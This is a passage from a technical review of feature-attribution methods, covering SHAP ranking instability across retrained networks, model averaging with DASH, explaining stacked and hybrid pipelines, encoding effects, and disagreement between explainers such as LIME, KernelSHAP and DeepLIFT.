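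Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step. The proof is therefore correct, but it assumes the Rashomon property, and Lean does not test whether real networks have it. Lean also verified about 300 further results, many of which rest on additional assumptions about boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues say the theorem applies to neural networks if training makes one feature dominant in each correlated group and any feature in the group can become dominant.

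### How often rankings flipped

They then measured how often feature rankings differ between networks in practice, using 569 tumour samples with 30 features (435 feature pairs). They trained 20 networks with different seeds, ranked the features with KernelSHAP, and counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. As a control, they explained one network 20 times with different background rows.

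| What varied | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate | Flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained networks | 380 of 435 | 28% | 40% |
| 20 backgrounds of 50 rows, one network | 47 of 435 | 3% | 0% |
| 20 backgrounds of 200 rows, one network | 18 of 435 | 2% | 0% |

The last column covers two measurements of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98. Their order never changed between backgrounds, so KernelSHAP's noise doesn't explain the 40%. The control is consistent with the results of Hwang and colleagues, who generally found that, on small data sets, retraining caused more variation than the explainer did.

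However, each seed also changed the split between training and test rows, so the 380 pairs overstate the effect of the seed alone. Caraker and colleagues repeated the test on boosted trees with fixed training and test rows, and the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They did not report the same check for the networks.

The theorem also cannot explain all 380 unstable pairs. The paper places both features in the same correlated group for about 301 of the 435 pairs, so at least 79 unstable pairs must combine features from different groups. Ordinary noise between networks probably explains these, since many features may have nearly equal importance without being correlated.

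### Where the theorem does not apply

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features among boosted trees in a data set of 32,581 loans, probably the one that Pratama and Tseng used. The applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so retraining never reversed their order.

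It is less clear how large the difference must be to stop the flips. Caraker and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on two correlated features with slightly different coefficients. When the correlation was 0.9 and the coefficients differed by 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one of their tables and 0% in another. At a correlation of 0.7, the same difference stopped the flips.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the training procedure always produces the same model. Without random sampling of rows and columns, XGBoost gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds. Training a network with a fixed seed, fixed data and fully repeatable software also produces a single model, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary, and the ranking may change when the data is next updated. Nor does the theorem apply if the procedure has a built-in preference for one feature, for example because the lender penalises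 the use of the other.

### Averaging over several models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values over the models. For each pair of features, it then computes

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average gap}|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where the gap is the difference in importance between the two features in one model and $s$ is its standard deviation across models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, DASH reports a tie.

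The tie rule is essential because averaging shrinks the gap between two truly interchangeable features but leaves its sign random. Without the rule, two separate averages of 25 models would still disagree about the order of such features half of the time. With only five models, however, the rule would wrongly separate about 12% of tied pairs if the gaps are normally distributed, because five models give a poor estimate of $s$.

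Features that differ slightly in importance need many models. To get the order right 95% of the time, the required number is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average gap and $\sigma$ its true standard deviation across models. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area in boosted trees, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120 models.

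In simulations with boosted trees, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the tumour data, the order of the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" flipped 45% of the time with one model, 30% with averages of 25, and never with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would contain the same ones. By their formula, about 14% of independent 50-model averages would still have the wrong order.

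Averaging takes a lot of computation for networks, because a lender would have to train and explain 25 of them instead of one. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only if some pairs remain uncertain. But their quick test for finding such pairs from a single model doesn't work on networks, because it counts splits in decision trees.

### Does the average describe the deployed model?

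Equally accurate networks do not necessarily get the same explanation. Suppose that 13 of 25 networks compute $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ and the other 12 compute $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the average attributions are 0.51 and 0.49, and DASH would report a tie. But if the lender uses one of the first 13, raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the applicant's score by 0.8, while raising $x_2$ by one unit raises it by only 0.2. An applicant who was told that the two features mattered equally might try to raise $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

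Caraker and colleagues intend DASH to explain what a training procedure usually learns, which they accept is a different goal from explaining one model. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. But they suggest that lenders use the average in rejection notices and name income and debt ratio as joint reasons. Such a notice would stay the same after retraining, but it could misdescribe the model that rejected the applicant.

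In their simulation of 6,602 rejected applicants, with five correlated kinds of income among the features, 43% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 boosted-tree models the lender used. But the lender scores an applicant with only one model, so the other 24 matter less to the applicant than to a researcher who wants to know which features predict default, or to an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's next model will behave like the current one.

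A stable order in the average is also weak evidence of the order in any single model. If 25 models give a $Z$ of exactly 1.96, DASH treats the order as settled. But by the same normal approximation, about 35% of the individual models have the opposite order, and the deployed model could easily be one of them.

Averaged attributions do describe the deployed model if the lender uses the mean output of all 25 networks as its prediction. Shapley values are additive, so the mean of the networks' attributions is the exact attribution for their mean output, provided that every explanation uses the same background data and output scale. In the example, the combined model is $0.51x_1 + 0.49x_2$, so it is correct to report the two features as nearly equal. The lender would have to average the signed attributions separately for each applicant. DASH averages absolute values, so a feature with an attribution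 of 0.2 in one network and −0.2 in another would score 0.2, even though the two cancel in the combined prediction. The lender would also have to run all 25 networks for every application.

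## How should a stacked or hybrid pipeline be explained?

A stacked or hybrid pipeline is usually best explained as one function of its original inputs. In a lending model, for example, the explainer changes an applicant's income or loan amount, runs every component and records the final output, so the attributions describe the model that makes the decision. This requires access to every component, and it is slow because each prediction runs the whole pipeline.

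If this is impractical, the user can explain each base learner separately and combine the attributions, or explain the last component first and pass its attributions back through the earlier ones. Combining attributions is exact only with certain meta-learners. Passing them back works with more kinds of pipeline but is usually an approximation.

### Combining the base learners' attributions

Shapley values are linear. If a stack's output is a weighted sum of its base learners' outputs,

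$$f(x) = c + \sum_m w_m h_m(x),$$

then each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in the base learners:

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_m w_m\,\phi_i(h_m).$$

For example, suppose two base learners return $p_1 = x_1$ and $p_2 = x_2$, and the meta-learner is a logistic regression with log-odds of $-2 + 3p_1 + p_2$. The input is (1, 1) and the background row is (0, 0). Each base learner uses one feature, which has an attribution of 1. On the log-odds scale, the stack's attributions are therefore 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which add up to the rise from −2 to 2.

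The result is different on the probability scale.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.119 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.731 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 0.269 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 0.881 |

Adding $x_1$ raises the probability by 0.612 and adding $x_2$ raises it by 0.150, whether or not the other is present. These increases are therefore the attributions, and their ratio is about 4 to 1. Weighting the base learners 3 to 1 instead gives 0.571 and 0.190, even after rescaling to the correct total.

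Weights of 0.612 and 0.150 would fit this input, but not every input. If $x_1$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the attribution for $x_2$ becomes 0.197, although neither $x_2$ nor $p_2$ has changed.

Combining attributions is therefore exact for a soft-voting ensemble, which averages probabilities, and for a stack with a linear regression as its meta-learner. If the meta-learner is a logistic regression, it is exact only on the log-odds scale. The base learners must use the same background rows, and their attributions must be on the scale that the meta-learner receives. The scales are easy to mismatch because TreeExplainer explains most boosted-tree classifiers in log-odds by default, while the meta-learner usually receives probabilities. If the meta-learner also receives the original features, the sum must also include their direct effects.

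Khan, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection*, built a stack that partly suits this approach. Four tree ensembles each estimate the probability that a web address is a phishing link, and a logistic regression combines their estimates. Two of the ensembles, a random forest and extra trees (a more randomised variant), average probabilities over their trees, so TreeSHAP can explain their outputs exactly. The other two, XGBoost and CatBoost, add up log-odds, so their probabilities would need a different explainer. The researchers instead explained the whole stack with a model-agnostic explainer, which works on the probability scale but relies on sampling.

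No such shortcut exists for the credit stack that Pratama and Tseng built, because its meta-learner is a neural network with two hidden layers. The stack also has five base learners, and each one's score for a test applicant is the average from five copies trained on different parts of the data, so 25 models feed the meta-learner. Explaining one copy of each base learner would leave out the other 20 models.

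Permutation importance scores do not combine linearly, even for a simple average of two models. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the model $x_1$ has scores of 2 and 0, and the model $x_2$ has scores of 0 and 2. Averaging these gives 1 for each column, but the averaged model, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, has a score of 0.5 for each, because squared error is not linear in the predictions. LIME's coefficients do combine linearly, but only if every run uses the same altered copies, features and penalty.

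Separate explanations are still useful for checking whether the base learners rely on the same features. In the credit stack, the top-ten lists of any two base learners shared 86% of their features on average, and loan grade and loan-to-income ratio were in every top three. The importance of whether the loan was for a business venture varied much more, with a standard deviation of 83% of its mean.

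### Passing attributions backwards

Chen and colleagues developed a method called G-DeepSHAP for pipelines that are too slow to explain as a whole or that belong to several companies. It starts at the final output and works back towards the original features. For a stack with base outputs $p_m$, an input $x$ and a background row $b$, the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_m \phi_i(p_m)\,\frac{\phi_m(g)}{p_m(x)-p_m(b)}.$$

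Here $\phi_m(g)$ is the attribution of base output $p_m$ in the meta-learner, and $\phi_i(p_m)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in base learner $m$. If the denominator is zero, the method sets the fraction to zero. It repeats the calculation for each background row and averages the results.

Suppose a bank's model attributes 0.12 of an applicant's default probability to a credit score that is 60 points below the background customer's. If late payments account for 45 of those points and a short credit history for 15, the rule assigns 0.09 to late payments and 0.03 to the short history.

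The bank doesn't need the credit bureau's model for this. For each background customer, it sends the bureau the credit score's attribution, and the bureau divides it among its own features and returns the result. Both companies must use the same background customers, so the bureau needs records on all of them. Each company's explainer must also pass the additivity check for its component. Chen and colleagues prove that the final attributions then have the right total. They use TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for networks and exact Shapley values for linear models.

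Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided incorrectly. In the stacking example, the method treats the conversion from log-odds to probability as a last step and scales down the attributions of 3 and 1 proportionally.

| Approach, on the probability scale | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stack as one function (exact) | 0.612 | 0.150 | 0.762 |
| Base learners weighted 3 to 1 (0.75 and 0.25) | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
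| Backwards through the components | 0.571 | 0.190 | 0.762 |

An additivity check would catch the error in the second row but not the one in the third.

A pipeline's attributions can be wrong even if every component's attributions are exact Shapley values. Let the base learners be $p_1 = x_1x_2$ and $p_2 = x_1$, and let the meta-learner multiply them. At (1, 1) with background (0, 0), the output rises only if both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The backward method first gives 0.5 to each base learner. It then splits the first learner's share equally between the two features and gives all of the second's to $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 0.75 and $x_2$ gets 0.25. The error arises because the explanation of the meta-learner includes the case $p_1 = 1$, $p_2 = 0$, which no values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can produce.

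Chen and colleagues compared their method with KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, another estimator that samples coalitions. They set the features that had the largest positive or negative attributions to reference values and measured how much the output changed.

| Pipeline | Speed | Result of the replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees predicting mortality, followed by a loss function | about 100 times faster than all three | close to the best for positive attributions, best for negative ones |
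| Image network feeding boosted trees that recognise handwritten zeros | about 10 times faster | similar to IME, better than KernelSHAP and LIME |
| Fraud and credit scores feeding a bank's model | about 10 times faster than LIME, and far faster than KernelSHAP and IME | close to KernelSHAP and IME, better than LIME |

These results support using the method to find the most influential features quickly. But the tests mainly measure whether the right features come first, and an explainer can do well on them even if its attributions differ noticeably from the exact values. The images have 784 pixels, so KernelSHAP's sampling error is probably large, and doing better than KernelSHAP is not a demanding test. A more direct test would compare the method's attributions with exact Shapley values on a few cases. For the bank pipeline, which has 22 features, this would take about 4.2 million predictions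 per case with one background row.

Chen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for debugging and for generating scientific hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using an interpretable model. They make an exception for pipelines shared between companies, where neither is feasible. A lender using such a pipeline should describe the resulting attributions as approximate.

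### How recent studies explained their stacks

Four studies from 2026 explained the whole stack as one function, and none used the backward method. Two are the credit and phishing studies above. The third, *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026), used a logistic regression to combine a nearest-neighbour model with AdaBoost, an early boosting method. The fourth, *Robust Chemometric Machine Learning Framework for Screening-Stage Triage in Antidoping Urine Analysis* (Park and Son, 2026), built a stack that flags suspicious urine samples from athletes.

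| Study | Features | Background rows | Cases explained | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratama and Tseng | 17 | 200 | 100 | sign consistency across applicants, agreement with LIME |
| Khan and colleagues | 24 | not stated | not stated | comparison with one base learner |
| Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi | 20 | 50 | 200 | comparison with permutation importance |
| Park and Son | 148 | 200 | 137 | comparison of five models |

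None of the four papers describes rerunning SHAP on the same cases, so readers cannot tell how much the scores depend on the sampled coalitions or background rows. The checks the papers do report seem stronger than they are.

Khan and colleagues compared the stack's attributions with exact TreeSHAP values for its XGBoost base learner and found that they agreed closely. The same family of features dominates both lists, but average subdomain length ranks first for the stack and address length ranks first for XGBoost. Character randomness in the address ranked first in a preliminary XGBoost model and ninth in the tuned one. Extra trees would have been a useful second comparison because it was 96.7% accurate, compared with about 94% for XGBoost.

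Park and Son found that four of their five best models ranked the substances similarly, and took this as evidence for the top model. However, the first and fourth models are probably the same model. Their listed settings differ only in the rule that sets the decision threshold, and they have the same scores on both measures that don't depend on a threshold. SHAP explains the output before any threshold is applied, so these two would agree in any case.

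Park and Son's example explanation also has an unclear scale. It runs from a baseline of 0.5 to an output of 6.196, which cannot be a probability. If the numbers are log-odds, the baseline corresponds to a probability of 62%, which is hard to reconcile with a model that flagged only 80 of 684 samples at a threshold of 37%. Adding the attributions to the baseline and comparing the total with the model's predicted probability would have exposed the problem. They also used SHAP 0.48.0, and if they kept its default limit of ten non-zero attributions, at least 138 of the 148 substances scored zero in every explanation.

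In the ovarian cancer study, the top feature had a permutation importance of 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The next four scored between 0.014 and 0.023, with standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.017, so their order is uncertain. Shuffling the fifth measurement of CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, lost less than one correct prediction in 208 on average. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi nevertheless list CA-125 among the strongest predictors, partly because it ranked fourth in their SHAP results. They also cite agreement with a model's built-in feature importance, but scikit-learn's stacks have no built-in importance, so that ranking must come from a different model.

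The top feature in that study records whether the participant has a personal history of ovarian cancer or a closely related cancer. According to Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, these answers predate the outcome, but such a dominant feature still deserves a careful check for leakage, the use of information that would not be available at prediction time. Explaining the whole stack is useful here because it shows that the model depends on this one answer.

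An earlier example is a stack that identifies 11 varieties of maize from photographs and reflected light. In *Identification of maize kernel varieties based on interpretable ensemble algorithms*, Bi, Bi and colleagues (2025) chose the stack's base learners with a score that weights accuracy and diversity equally. Diverse learners often improve a stack, but they are more likely to rely on different features, so an explanation of one learner may not represent the others.

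Bi and colleagues report that five wavelengths had a positive effect on identification. If the attributions explain class probabilities, such an effect has to be stated for a particular variety. The 11 probabilities always add up to 1, so by linearity each wavelength's attributions for the 11 varieties add up to 0. A wavelength that raises the probability of one variety must therefore lower the probability of at least one other.

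In three of the 2026 studies, the stack was hardly better than a single model. The phishing stack classified about 20 more of 49,590 addresses correctly than extra trees did. Among 6,517 applicants, the credit stack caught six more defaults than a random forest and wrongly declined four fewer people. The cancer stack was not significantly more accurate than AdaBoost alone (p = 0.50). For the phishing and credit data, using the single model would have allowed exact TreeSHAP attributions with little loss of accuracy at the chosen thresholds.

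### Embeddings, principal components and other derived features

Hybrid pipelines add another difficulty because their last component often uses features that an earlier one created. Principal components, for example, are weighted sums of the original columns, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

Suppose that $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both standardised. The first stage replaces them with $z_1 = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2 = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, and the second stage computes $z_1+z_2$. This sum equals $\sqrt2\,x_1$, so the pipeline ignores savings. At the input (1, 1) with background (0, 0), the end-to-end attributions are 1.41 for income and 0 for savings. The attributions for the second stage alone are 1.41 for $z_1$ and 0 for $z_2$. Since $z_1$ gives equal weight to income and savings, a reader who saw only these would probably conclude that both matter equally.

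The backward method fails here too. Because $z_2$ does not differ from its background value, the rule leaves it out and divides the 1.41 equally between income and savings. Chen and colleagues state that their rule is exact if every component is linear, but this example is an exception. If savings are 0.9 instead of 1, $z_2$ is no longer zero and the rule correctly gives 1.41 and 0. Exact ties like this are rare with principal components but more common when the earlier component is a small tree model, which can return only a limited number of values.

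Embedding columns are harder to interpret than principal components because they have no simple formula. Their order is also arbitrary. If retraining produces the same network with its embedding columns in a different order, and the second stage adjusts to match, every prediction stays the same but "column 17" means something else. Importance scores for individual embedding columns therefore can't be compared between training runs.

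A useful intermediate step is to treat all the embedding columns as one feature. In Yang and Vasistha's credit pipeline, this would measure how much the graph information matters compared with the ordinary columns. To find which repayments or earlier loans matter, the explainer has to change those records and run the graph network again. This takes a lot of computation, and changing one customer's records can also alter the embeddings of connected customers.

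Credit scores are also derived features. When Chen and colleagues explained only the bank's model in their simulated pipeline, the fraud and credit scores were among the most important features. Tracing these scores back to the original inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. An applicant can understand these reasons and check them for errors.

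The original data can also contain derived features. Pratama and Tseng found that loan grade was the second most important feature in their stack, while interest rate ranked 12th of 17 and a record of earlier default ranked 16th. In their logistic regression, interest rate and earlier default were both among the strongest predictors. They attribute the difference to the grade being a function of interest rate and credit history, although they did not test how the lender set it. If they are right, a rejection notice based on the stack's attributions would leave out earlier defaults even when these had lowered the applicant's grade. A lender that knows how it calculates the grade can include that step in the function it explains.

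The most important feature in their stack, the loan as a share of income, is also derived. Suppose a model's output is this ratio. An applicant wants to borrow 20,000 on an income of 40,000, and the background customer borrowed 10,000 on an income of 50,000. The applicant's ratio is 0.5 and the background customer's is 0.2, a difference of 0.3. If the ratio is a column of its own, it gets the full 0.3, and the columns for loan amount and income get nothing. If the prediction function recalculates the ratio from the other two columns, the loan amount gets 0.225 and income gets 0.075. The second explanation is more useful to an applicant who could ask for a smaller loan. Recalculating the ratio also prevents the explainer from creating rows in which the ratio contradicts the loan and income.

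### One-hot columns and other changes of encoding

One-hot encoding turns a categorical variable into several columns of zeros and ones. An explainer that receives these columns treats each one as a separate feature, and its attributions depend on how the columns are defined.

Suppose that renting adds 0.2 to an applicant's risk compared with owning a home or having a mortgage. The applicant rents and the background customer owns. If the model calculates the effect as 0.2 × rents, the "rents" column gets an attribution of 0.2. Many programs leave out one column to avoid redundancy. If "rents" is left out, the model becomes 0.2 − 0.2 × owns − 0.2 × mortgage, and the "owns" column gets the 0.2 instead. The predictions are identical, but the stated reason changes from "you rent" to "you do not own your home". If the columns are treated as a single housing status feature, that feature gets 0.2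 under both encodings.

In this example, adding up the attributions of the housing columns also gives 0.2 under both encodings. But when features interact, the sum can differ from the group's attribution. Suppose the output is 1 for renters with a low income and 0 for everyone else. The applicant is a renter with a low income, and the background customer is an owner with a high income. The table compares a model that checks only the "rents" column with one that also checks that "owns" is zero. Both models give the same output for every possible person.

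| Model | Sum over the housing columns | Housing as one feature |
|---|---|---|
| checks "rents" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| checks "rents" and "owns" | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The second model gives a different sum because the explainer tests it on people who both rent and own, or do neither. Treating housing as one feature avoids these impossible rows. For groups that do not overlap, Chen and colleagues propose adding up the attributions within each group. This is fast and preserves the total, but it does not remove the effect of impossible combinations. When they grouped genes into biological pathways, some genes belonged to several pathways, so they also rescaled the sums to restore the correct total.

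The same reasoning applies to numerical columns that record nearly the same thing. The ovarian cancer model has five features for the participant's age at different points in the study. Their separate permutation scores range from −0.004 to 0.023. Shuffling all five features together would measure the model's dependence on age better than any single score.

Preprocessing that uses only one column, such as taking the logarithm of income or dividing age into bands, does not change SHAP attributions. The explainer gets the same outputs whether it swaps values before or after this step, as long as it uses the same background rows. Attributions can change when a step splits a column or combines information from several. For example, Pratama and Tseng used the five most similar applicants to fill in the interest rates missing from almost 10% of applications. Their explanations start after this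 step, so they can attribute part of a decision to an interest rate that was not in the applicant's record.

To explain the original features, the user can pass the explainer one column per feature and do the encoding and imputation inside the prediction function. Numeric codes for categories are safe with KernelSHAP if the background consists of real rows, because KernelSHAP only copies values from those rows. LIME needs a list of the categorical columns, or it will treat the codes as quantities.

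Grouping can also remove KernelSHAP's sampling error. The 17 columns of the credit data come from only 11 original features, so KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition with about as much computation as its usual sample requires. The user only has to turn off the default limit on non-zero attributions, which would otherwise set one of the 11 to zero.

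## Which explainer is most reliable on a neural network?

No explainer is the most reliable on every neural network. If a network has few enough inputs for KernelSHAP to evaluate every coalition, KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values for the chosen background data, and there is little reason to use an approximation. With more inputs, gradient-based methods are much faster and usually more repeatable, but they often calculate something other than Shapley values. LIME's results depend heavily on its settings. The comparisons below leave out permutation importance because it does not explain single predictions.

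### How often explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They counted results as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

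The researchers then measured disagreement on several models, including a network that predicts whether a defendant has a high risk score from COMPAS, a tool used in American courts. The data cover 4,937 defendants and seven features. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods in pairs. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for those defendants.

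Sampling error doesn't explain this result. KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions of the seven features, and the researchers increased the other methods' sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but some of that overlap is guaranteed. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three features, and random lists share 71% of their features on average.

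In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their intuition (32%). Another 23% said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way of resolving them.

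Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky because people often run an explainer to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and they would discard the explanation that showed that it does.

### When different answers are both correct

Many disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For example, let the model be $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the input (1, 4) and the baseline (0, 0).

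| Method | What it calculates | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output at the input | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | average slope over noisy copies of the input | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | slope times the feature's value | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | average slope on the way from the baseline, times the change in the feature | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | average change in output when the feature joins a coalition | 2 | 4 |

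The first two methods correctly rank $x_1$ first, because raising it by one unit changes the output more, while the other three correctly rank $x_2$ first, because it accounts for more of the output. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on real data. Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

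*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the original one. They differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that if the original model is not linear, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another. The proof constructs the second neighbourhood deliberately, so it doesn't show that all methods do equally well on the inputs a user cares about. The framework does not cover DeepLIFT.

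Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is usually "ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. That is true of the table above, but not of a KernelSHAP run with too few coalitions, which gives an inaccurate estimate of a well-defined value. Giving both methods the same baseline and output scale and then increasing their sample sizes helps separate the two cases. If the gap shrinks, it came from sampling error; otherwise, the methods probably calculate different things, for example because they fill in absent features or divide up interactions differently, the two sources of disagreement that *GRANITE* (2026) identifies.

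Even in a test with known answers, correct Shapley values can look like errors. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated data in which the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds. They set the true importance of each feature to 0.5 and report that the SHAP explainers always favoured one feature. But exact Shapley values can also be uneven. Suppose the first condition holds for half of the population and the second for 80%, independently. For someone who meets both, the exact attributions are −0.4 and −0.1. The uneven SHAP scores may therefore be correct Shapley values that measure something different from the importance set in the test. The tests also cover only tree models.

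### Two robustness tests that seem to conflict

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) report that LIME and SHAP are far less robust than DeepLIFT on neural networks. For each test case, they generated up to 100 similar cases by moving its values slightly towards those of a typical case nearby, and kept those that the network put in the same class. The robustness score is the average rank correlation between the original case's explanation and those of the cases they kept. The table gives the scores as percentages.

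| Data set | Features | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 17.77 | 13.50 | 85.03 |
| Bank marketing | 14 | 33.11 | 10.29 | 78.74 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 16 | 22.80 | 9.34 | 84.23 |
| Cancer | 15 | 56.11 | 17.33 | 98.40 |
| White wine | 9 | 53.99 | 36.08 | 92.96 |

The differences are large, but the score combines the effects of changing the case and drawing new random samples. If two LIME explanations of the same applicant had a rank correlation of 0.2, the score would be about 20% even if every neighbour were identical to the applicant. Explaining the unchanged case 100 times would have separated these effects.

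Vascotto and colleagues do not state the number of samples or which version of SHAP they used. This matters most for the wine data, which has nine features. KernelSHAP's default settings evaluate every coalition of nine features, so a fixed background would leave no sampling noise. A score of 36% therefore suggests few samples, a changing background or real variation in the Shapley values. Vascotto and colleagues also chose DeepLIFT because it had been more consistent than other network methods in preliminary experiments, which favours it in a comparison of consistency.

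Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about LIME in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, but they tested no neural networks. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. Across logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 data sets, LIME was the most robust explainer and KernelSHAP the least.

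They tested robustness by making 20 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the explanation changed. To test faithfulness, they altered features and checked whether those with larger attributions changed the prediction more. The table shows average scores for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, on cases that all three models classified correctly.

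| Method | Average change in explanation (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| Feature ablation | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both put SHAP last. LIME scored higher than SHAP on all five data sets that Vascotto and colleagues used. The studies disagree on whether LIME is robust, and they compared it with different alternatives.

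Part of this difference comes from the definition of robustness. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that the word can refer to several distinct measures. Suppose a small change in the input turns the attributions 0.300, 0.012, 0.011 and 0.010 into 0.300, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The attribution vector changes by less than 1% of its length, so the explanation is very robust by a measure based on size. But the second and fourth features swap ranks, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.2. If every attribution doubles instead, the rank correlation is 1 even though the values have changed by 100%.

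The settings probably matter as well. Pereira and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 200 samples, although their data sets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. Two hundred samples cannot determine 1,776 attributions, so the results were likely to be unstable. They gave LIME a kernel width of only 0.1. With many features, a kernel this narrow lets the ridge penalty shrink all the coefficients towards zero, which would make LIME look stable and also explain its low faithfulness. They conclude that LIME was unreliable with these kernel settings.

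A third comparison contradicts this ranking on similar models. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found SHAP consistently more robust than LIME on tree-based models. One possible reason is that people usually explain such models with TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions. A ranking of SHAP and LIME is of little use unless it specifies the version of each explainer, the number of samples and the kernel width.

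### Faithfulness scores also favour some methods

Feature ablation's score of 0.82 is less impressive than it looks because the faithfulness test works in nearly the same way as feature ablation itself, as Pereira and colleagues themselves point out. The three methods scored almost equally on a second faithfulness measure, which removes features in order of importance.

A test that changes one feature at a time can give even an exact Shapley explanation the worst possible score. Suppose a network computes $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0).

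| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drop in output when only this feature is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing because the other keeps the maximum at 1. The correlation between the two rows is −1. Feature ablation would score 1, even though it assigns no importance to the two features that produce most of the output.

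### KernelSHAP and model-specific values on molecules

Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models*, compared methods that are all meant to calculate Shapley values. For each of ten proteins, they trained four types of model to predict whether a chemical compound acts on that protein, using 2,048 yes-or-no features of the compound's structure. Two of the four types were support vector machines (SVMs), which classify a compound by its similarity to training examples.

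| Model | Method compared with KernelSHAP | Exact? | Agreement with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | yes, if features are independent | high (correlation 0.97) |
| Neural network | DeepSHAP | no | low |
| SVM, radial basis function | SVERAD | yes | low |
| SVM, Tanimoto similarity | SVETA | yes | low |

The distributions of feature importance differed in three of the four cases, although all the models were highly accurate. For the SVMs, part of the disagreement may arise because the methods define attributions differently. SVERAD and SVETA give attributions in log-odds, whereas KernelSHAP usually explains probabilities. They also work directly from the SVM's similarity formula, while KernelSHAP fills in absent features from background data.

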